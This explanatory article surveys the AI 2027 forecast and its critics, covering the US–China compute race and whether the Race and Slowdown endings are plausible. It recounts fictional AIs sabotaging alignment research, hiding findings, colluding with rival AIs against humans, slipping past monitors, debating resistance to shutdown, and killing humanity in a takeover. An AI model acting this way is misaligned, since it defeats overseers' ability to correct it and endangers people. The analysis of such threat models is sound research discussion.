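# The dispute over AI 2027's race and slowdown endings

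## What the two endings say

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop up to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 under the name of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In the story, the United States and China compete to build superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the Race ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the Slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down and builds a safer one, and the United States then resumes the contest and wins. Critics have since disputed whether the two countries would race so closely, whether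 either ending is plausible, and whether telling such a story encourages the race it warns about.

### How the authors wrote it

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted a similar forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander, a blogger, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later. AI 2027 took more than a year to write. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, said in the AXRP podcast episode *50* (Filan, 2026) that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

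The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work.

The authors wrote the Race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then added the Slowdown ending, which starts from the same premises, to show the most likely way humans could stay in control. Lifland told Filan that they wanted to show what success could look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They had also tried for some time to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment (giving an AI the goals its developers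 intend) within two or three months, but every version required governments to behave unrealistically well. The slowdown is therefore short because of what the authors thought Washington and Beijing might realistically do, and its length is weak evidence of how much time they thought safety needed.

AI 2027 is named for the year its team thought most likely for the events it describes, but their median estimates were later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the key stretch of rapid progress had moved to 2028, and other team members expected it in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the futures the team had in mind.

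### The story up to October 2027

OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. Its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. OpenBrain plans to build AIs that are good at AI research and use them to make the next ones faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier leaves out the other main source of progress, compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) available to train and run AI. Compute keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is only about five times faster than normal.

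Better AIs do better AI research, which produces still better AIs. AI 2027 calls the resulting rapid rise in ability an intelligence explosion. In the Race ending, this explosion takes OpenBrain from AI that can do all of its coding, in March 2027, to superintelligence in December.

China's General Secretary doesn't order a national AI effort until mid-2026. By then China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, partly because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to it, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. Chinese companies begin to pool their research under DeepCent, and most of the new chips go to a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Weaker models still hold back Chinese research, so the intelligence services prepare to steal an American one. In February 2027 they take the weights (the files that make up a trained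 model) of Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, and finish in less than two hours. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage, since 40% of China's compute is now at the Tianwan site, which has no connection to outside networks.

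The theft narrows the gap, but DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. China has 10% of the world's compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain has 20% and American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10, a difference AI 2027 attributes mainly to chips. American officials draw up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of rival American companies and to attack Chinese ones. They also consider an arms-control treaty but would rather extend their lead. The Chinese government has more reason to want a treaty because it expects to fall further behind, but its overtures to US diplomats lead nowhere.

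In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training that mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. The training rewarded honesty reliably only where the company could check the answers, and elsewhere appearing honest scored just as well. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it gives almost no weight to what people want. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

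Agent-3, an older model, catches Agent-4 after finding that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, almost as if they had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover when the task gives no reason for them. Each finding has a possible innocent explanation, and the probes sometimes raise false alarms.

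In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the uproar, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and US officials to manage OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the Slowdown ending, so two members switching sides would change the result.

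### The Race ending

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 proceeds more carefully. By November 2027, Agent-4 has built Agent-5. OpenBrain uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but most are too weak to understand it, and Agent-4 is colluding with it.

China makes its largest offer that month. DeepCent is now three months behind, and the General Secretary understands that advanced American AI could topple his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their argument that the AIs are misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he sides with them and refuses. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance of human control at about December 2027, so this refusal is one of the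 last human decisions in the branch that could have changed the outcome.

In early 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. Despite their different goals, the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by opening special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of the year these zones are producing a million robots a month, which gives the AIs the industry they would need to survive without people. Lifland told Filan that the AIs in this ending want to be nearly certain they can survive on their own before they act.

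In the race ending, the United States and China make peace in 2029. At their AIs' suggestion, they agree to replace those systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which supposedly wants both countries to flourish. International monitors oversee the replacement of the chips. The real compromise is between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. By 2030 the only places left for the robot economy to expand are the areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors. The weapons are only one possible mechanism. Lifland says the authors consider the result overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything.

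### The Slowdown ending

In the Slowdown ending, the American company OpenBrain slows down for a few months while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, continues. The US and Chinese governments do not agree to a pause. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the Race ending.

OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about the model's earlier work. The copies contradict one another because they cannot agree on a story, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had been hiding findings it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, whereas Agent-4 reasoned in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry more information than words but that humans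 cannot follow. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this choice pivotal and hopes that real researchers will remember the story when they face it. Readable reasoning makes Safer-1 slower, with a multiplier of about 20, against 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing, and by January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

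OpenBrain loses its lead during these months, and the government tries to restore it by getting the company more chips. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By now AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so China can no longer make up for a shortage of chips with brilliant researchers.

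In December China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a complete halt, a merged international project, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips were doing. The AIs in the story are confident that such a scheme could work if both sides could help design it and inspect the results. The main obstacle is political, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. The talks produce nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls.

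Safer-3 presents the President with three strategies in February 2028. He can hold American AI back and let China overtake, race until the United States can crush its rival, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and lowers the risk of war. He chooses to race. Kokotajlo and colleagues take the name of this strategy, "We win, they lose", from the investor Marc Andreessen. OpenBrain's multiplier is then 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, but a careful rebuild like OpenBrain's would put it further behind. It settles for a quick alignment method, which fails. When American diplomats warn of the misalignment at a summit in June, the Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run tests that the American AI designed, and the tests wrongly clear DeepCent-2.

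In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches OpenBrain's superintelligence, Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4 and its American partners will get most of the resources in space, while DeepCent-2 will get the rest and leave Earth to Safer-4. The two AIs then draft a decoy peace treaty for the public. Under it, both countries will switch to chips that can run only a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the hidden bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing the cover story. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that carries United Nations branding but is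 obviously under American control.

In the slowdown ending, humanity survives and the Oversight Committee controls the superintelligence. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives up this power to democratic institutions or keeps it indefinitely, and presents both as plausible.

### A forecast and not a recommendation

*AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, and its introduction describes the work as "not a recommendation or exhortation." Readers could still easily take the Slowdown ending for advice because people survive in it. Where the story divides, the authors say that they prefer slowing down to racing but do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. They repeat this after the Slowdown ending, which they describe as a best guess at how people might muddle through with some luck. They also say that it makes optimistic assumptions about solving alignment.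 Lifland told Filan more bluntly that OpenBrain had too little time to be confident that its improvements worked, and they turned out to work.

The authors published their own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It proposes a "verified slowdown", in which the United States and China would agree to develop AI more slowly and each could check that the other complies (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

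## Would the United States and China race this closely?

Some critics think AI 2027 underrates China, which could match the United States or overtake it. If so, the scenario overstates the American lead. Others think China is not trying to build superintelligence at all. That would remove the main reason OpenBrain's defenders give for keeping Agent-4 running, which is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

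Most of the critics who rate China more highly are responding to AI 2027 itself. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought it underestimated the chance of China matching or passing the United States. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a round-up of responses from the first few weeks, AI 2027's authors acknowledged that many people shared his doubts. Max Harms, in his own response to the scenario, doubted that China would clearly be "falling behind" or would "wake up" to the need to catch up. His objection matters to the plot, in which a lagging China commits to a national effort. The authors answered several of his other points but not this one.

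People who say that China isn't racing are usually disputing the race story in general rather than AI 2027 specifically. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in November 2024, before AI 2027 was published, found no substantive proof that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traced how American technology companies had used the race story to seek military contracts and lighter regulation.

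### The authors' case for an American lead

*Why America Wins*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, responds to the first group. It praises China's researchers, infrastructure and companies, but argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute."

AI 2027 estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even if smuggling continued and Chinese factories made more chips. Export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Together, these figures imply that China was adding roughly a sixth as much compute as the United States, too little to close a fivefold gap.

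AI 2027 still places DeepCent only a few months behind, on the grounds that a country's total compute matters less than the amount a single project can use. Many American companies share the American chips, so China could nearly catch up by pooling its own. The table shows the arithmetic, using shares of the world's advanced AI compute.

| Case | Leading US project | Leading Chinese project | US lead |
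|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools (2025) | Google, about 15% | DeepSeek, about 1% | about 15 times |
| China pools, the US does not (the forecast) | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Both countries pool everything | 75% | 15% | 5 times |

In the forecast, China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project by 2027, while the leading American company grows to 15 or 20 points. The fivefold lead returns if Washington also merges its companies' compute, as it partly does in the Slowdown ending. AI 2027 calls this forecast conservative because it assumes that the United States enforces its chip controls badly and barely pools its compute, while China pools nearly all of its compute within about a year. Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead.

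The close race also depends on Beijing's decision to pool China's chips. If China never pooled them, AI 2027's own figures imply that the American lead would be much larger than it is in the story.

Some critics replied that talent could make up for a shortage of chips. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The authors doubt that this gives China better researchers overall, since the United States recruits from the whole world. They also think algorithmic discoveries spread too easily for either country to keep a large advantage. Companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's staff. The authors say DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model had impressed many observers, bought a large stock of chips just before the controls took effect. Early reports put the cost of training its model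 at $6 million, while a later analysis put the company's real costs nearer $1.6 billion.

Their last argument about talent is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. They modelled a research workforce 1,000 times larger than today's, made up of AIs as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress would speed up only 25 times. On that scale, they say, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers." That doesn't follow, because diminishing returns are usually strongest at the top of the range, and a modest advantage could still matter. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times as many implies a gain of about 1.9 times from four times as many. That would not be negligible beside a chip lead of 1.5 to 2 times. They have better grounds for doubting that China has such an advantage, or could keep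 its discoveries to itself.

They treat energy as a smaller problem. China can supply more electricity, but a company needs the power only once it has the chips, and they expect the United States to find enough power through 2028.

Domestic chips are the more serious challenge. Huawei can produce chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it has relied on wafers (the silicon discs that carry the circuits) from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips. SMIC, which is trying to replace those wafers with Chinese ones, has lower yields and worse performance. To catch up fully, China would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. If American enforcement stays mediocre, the authors expect China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay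 its independence until the late 2030s.

How close the race would be depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. The authors concede that if it happens in the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position." With weak chip controls, they expect a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to "near zero in 2030". They think strict controls could preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond, so they urge Washington to tighten enforcement. That advice could itself encourage racing. Later in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander expected China to compete seriously on compute from about 2035, and then probably to pull far ahead because of its factories, energy supply and ability to sell chips at little profit.

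### The measured gap

So far, China has stayed fairly close behind the United States. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October 2026, fits this pattern. It scored 162 on the index. An American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, first exceeded that score on 23 April, six months earlier, as a commenter called StanislavKrym noted in a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Other estimates are similar:

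- A joint US–UK government assessment put Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to a CFR discussion, although Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best of them.
- Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, spoke in October of a lead of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
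- Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gave a range of six to nine months in November.

In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) described a Stanford University report that found China had nearly closed the gap in performance. This need not conflict with the other estimates, because a small difference in benchmark scores can still take months to close. Both kinds of measurement compare models that companies have made available, so they leave out any that laboratories in either country keep private.

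AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and that forecast has held up well. The two-month gap that frightens the Oversight Committee comes later, after Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and that part of the forecast remains untested.

The compute argument has held up less well than the forecast. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. In 2025, Alexander put the ratio at ten and estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. China's compute also remains scattered. Even so, the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind, a smaller gap than Alexander's estimate implies.

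One likely explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a repeated lag of a few months looks more like copying and release than independent invention. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chan accepts that distillation is serious but thinks it can improve a model only so far. He credits Chinese laboratories with real advances in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory a model needs. AI 2027 predicted that secrets would leak in both directions, but it may have underestimated how much leaks could help a country with few chips.

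### Whether Beijing is racing

In AI 2027, the General Secretary holds back until mid-2026, so the story is compatible with Lovely's evidence from 2024 and with much of what Chan told Congress in April 2026. Whether Beijing changed course in mid-2026, as AI 2027 predicted, is a harder test.

Chan described a Chinese government that wants to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals. In his account, policymakers and most of the industry in China are running "several different AI races", competing to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and put them into robots and vehicles. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than their American counterparts. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

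Official plans support this reading. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also found "no concerted move by the government to centralize compute", whereas AI 2027 depicts such a move as under way by mid-2026.

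Beijing has made a concentrated national effort in chips, which Chan compared to the Manhattan Project. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. They still lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but commercial use is probably years away. These figures fit both the authors' view that Chinese chips will arrive too late for 2027 and their worry about the 2030s.

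Other analysts see more urgency in Beijing. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the Communist Party as viewing AI as central to its strategic competition with the United States. Both descriptions could be true, since a government can care a great deal about AI without expecting superintelligence. Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, came close to this view in 2025 when he described China's plan as a "fast follow", in which it accepts a lag of one or two years in models and tries to win by applying them more widely. He wrote that most Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about that lag. He based this mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence, but it brings him closer to the second group of critics.

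The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft suggests that Beijing considers some AI knowledge worth guarding, but it exempts technology that companies have already made public. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The General Secretary in AI 2027 has a similar concern, but the essay doesn't show that China has decided to race. China's AI industry has also not gathered around one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American champions against "a rotating cast of dozens" in China.

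AI 2027 forecast that Beijing would begin to merge its AI companies by mid-2026, and on this evidence that did not happen. The forecast may still prove late rather than wrong, because in the story Beijing is reacting to AI progress, and real progress has been slower.

### What a slower pace does to the argument

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the forecast of $18 billion a year, but scores on a well-known coding benchmark and the speedup from using AI in AI research had both risen much more slowly than expected. In July they raised the overall figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

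At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 20 months from its publication to December 2026 cover about 15 months of the story, reaching roughly July 2026. China's failure to pool its compute is therefore weaker evidence against the scenario than the dates alone would imply, provided that political decisions slow down along with the technology.

The slower pace gives less support to AI 2027's case for an American lead. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow, which pushed their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, the transition would take place between about August 2027 and the end of 2028, without adjusting for that slower growth.

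The later dates extend into the period when *Why America Wins* predicts that weak chip controls will have reduced the American lead to almost nothing. In February 2026, Lifland's median forecast put fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later. By that reasoning, his timetable favours China. Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2029 for the same milestone, with superintelligence about a year later, is borderline.

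Two developments weigh against this. The American advantage in compute appears to have grown since 2024, from the authors' estimate of five times to Wang's seven, and CNAS described China's deficit in June 2026 as "large and growing". Forecasts have also moved earlier again, as *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) noted on 1 December 2026. The compute lead could still shrink quickly if Washington changed its policy. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

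### Could the United States afford to slow down?

In November 2026, Abu Baker argued that AI 2027 had been right about American progress but wrong to put Chinese models only one to three months behind. Because the gap was wider, he reasoned, the United States could slow down for, say, a month without losing its lead. The first steps of a slowdown would then need only an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not a treaty with China.

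StanislavKrym corrected the premise, noting that AI 2027 puts the United States about six months ahead of China in mid-2026 and narrows the gap only after Agent-2 is stolen. Abu Baker accepted the correction but kept his conclusion, which does not depend on the scenario being wrong. If China gained a month for every month the United States paused, a short pause would still leave most of a six-month lead.

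Tilmanr and Schaeffer think we should measure how the gap between the two countries would change if American companies slowed down, rather than how large it is now. That change depends on where Chinese capabilities come from. China develops some with its own chips, researchers and data, and derives others from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If it relies mostly on American sources, an American pause would also slow China, which would soon have nothing newer to copy. If it relies mostly on its own resources, it would keep going and eventually pass the United States. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

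Theft can also erase a lead of months, as it nearly does in the story. The same lead also shrinks faster once AI does much of the research. In the story's August 2027, DeepCent moves at about five times the normal pace, at which China would cover six months of ordinary progress in little more than five weeks. A pause therefore risks less if it comes before that acceleration. For a longer pause, Hal Brands argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, Washington would need to seriously pursue Chinese restraint in return.

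## Is either ending plausible?

Critics who call one of the endings implausible may mean that it is unlikely, because too many things would have to go right or wrong in turn. They may also mean that it is inconsistent, because the characters behave in ways that don't fit the abilities and aims they were given, or that it is undesirable, a future that could happen but that nobody should aim for. AI 2027's authors can accept that the Slowdown ending is unlikely, since they never presented it as what they most expected. An inconsistency would be a more serious problem, because the story would then not follow from its own premises.

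### Is the Slowdown ending too hopeful?

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review that gives his own views and not the institute's, he calls the Race ending the only realistic one of the two. He writes that the Slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He grants that the authors didn't mean it to be realistic and values it as an exercise in hope, but he thinks readers should know that this is what it is.

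People survive in that ending because four things happen:

- OpenBrain's overseers take the warning signs seriously while they can still act on them.
- Agent-4 doesn't resist when they restrict it and shut it down.
- Researchers solve alignment within a few months.
- The few people who then control the AI refrain from seizing power with it.

As an illustration, if each of the four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 16. The Race ending is also a long chain of events, but its result depends less on the details. If one method of killing people failed, misaligned AIs that ran both countries' economies could try another, and Harms doubts that they would need a bioweapon.

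He has specific doubts about the first step. He expects every alarm to be ambiguous, so people in power will learn to ignore alarms instead of changing course. In his experience, how much someone worries about misalignment depends mostly on what they already believed. Political leaders are used to managing people, and he thinks they would ask for better oversight of the AI they had rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. He doesn't hold this point firmly, because leaders with an engineering background might have some influence. Even in the story, the step is a close call: the evidence is circumstantial and the vote is 6–4.

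The alignment step depends on a chain of models. Researchers read Safer-1's reasoning to learn which training methods produce the goals they intended, and use what they learn to train Safer-2. People can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to check it, and each later model checks its successor. By the time Safer-4 arrives, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time. *AI 2027* acknowledges that a fault in an early link might go unnoticed until it is too late.

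Harms approves of keeping the AI's reasoning readable. But he warns that selecting hard for agents that seem safe is what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training an AI against the signals people use to catch it misbehaving. An AI can do well under such training by hiding its goals better.

### Why doesn't Agent-4 resist?

When OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, Agent-4 mostly carries on with its assigned work. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why it would let its overseers act without fighting back. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment and helps defend the company's network, so it should be able to see that its overseers are about to catch it.

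Kokotajlo called this a good objection, and the *AI 2027* team published his answer in their round-up of early responses. He had considered the problem while writing but left the story unchanged because he could think of several ways it might make sense. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get its way. The committee might make its decision out of Agent-4's sight and carry it out before Agent-4 could react. An earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. He added that if Agent-4 were persuasive enough to get the outcome it wanted, the result would be the Race ending, so readers could treat Dai's point as an objection to the plausibility of the Slowdown ending.

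That last answer is a large concession. The other answers show that the Slowdown ending isn't strictly contradictory, but they make it harder to believe. For instance, a committee would find it hard to keep a secret from the system that runs the company's cybersecurity. According to the scenario, Agent-4 has no reason to try anything dramatic while OpenBrain still trusts it, since it expects to design its own successor. This explains why it is patient in September 2027, but not why it remains passive in October, when that trust is collapsing. Harms similarly thinks, in his MIRI review, that Agent-4 would foresee the risk of a shutdown and prepare for it, partly because it would have read AI 2027.

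By early 2026 Kokotajlo had also conceded that it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thought Agent-4 would realistically find some way to resist.

### Is the Race ending too bleak?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario is inconsistent. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Most critics of the Race ending had instead argued that AI would not progress so fast. Buterin also expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he set that disagreement aside.

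Buterin starts with the biological attack that kills nearly everyone. Ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light could reduce the spread of airborne disease, and sensors could detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, within his suggested range of 10 to 20. He says a reduction of that size would stop even measles. Each case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so the claim holds near the top of his range but not at the bottom. An engineered disease could also be harder to stop than any existing one, and he accepts that his measures wouldn't cover every biological threat.

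Vitalik Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. He doesn't claim that these defenses would fully protect people, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had a lot to lose.

This defence works only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't disable all their systems at once by hacking, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin is hopeful about hacking because software developers could use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. He wants people to protect themselves against manipulation with their own AI, running on their own devices and loyal to them. It could be somewhat weaker than the AI trying to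 persuade them. He accepts that few people would have one in time, but thinks it would help a lot if politicians, officials and programmers did.

Some of his policy conclusions match those of many AI safety researchers. He favours slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. But he also thinks that hostility to open-source AI and enthusiasm for beating China become more dangerous if his argument is right. Both could leave one project so far ahead that nobody could stop its AI if it were misaligned.

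### Whose AI would defend people?

Kokotajlo (2025) replied the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack. But no such company exists in the Race ending, because nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI is DeepCent's, which is also misaligned and has made a deal with the strongest. These AIs develop nearly all the new medicines and machines, and can sabotage whatever would get in their way.

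This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Kokotajlo had to add to the story. The scenario doesn't describe what happens to the other American companies in the Race ending. Kokotajlo had imagined that OpenBrain and its AIs would absorb them, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business during 2028. Buterin's defence fails if that happens, but it has a much better chance if even one capable company stays independent and has an AI it can trust.

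Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, suggested that people could check whether their AI was holding back on defence by asking human experts to list the most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding defensive projects and leave out only those that would really stop it. A few employees might be suspicious, he said, but they couldn't convince their colleagues. Lukas Finnveden thought the check could have a substantial effect if the whole company insisted on it, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation. In the Race ending, however, the company's leaders trust the AI.

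Davidson and Finnveden also disagreed about whether several misaligned AIs would work together against people. Davidson thought that one AI might side with people and expose the rest, because people can offer rewards and have courts to enforce their promises. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough. He also expected that once the AIs were clever enough, people couldn't judge which was telling the truth.

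Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, which the authors had kept short and simple. He agreed that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier. He also challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, and predicted that it would run into trouble over who builds the defenders' AI, and when.

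### What if no single company leads?

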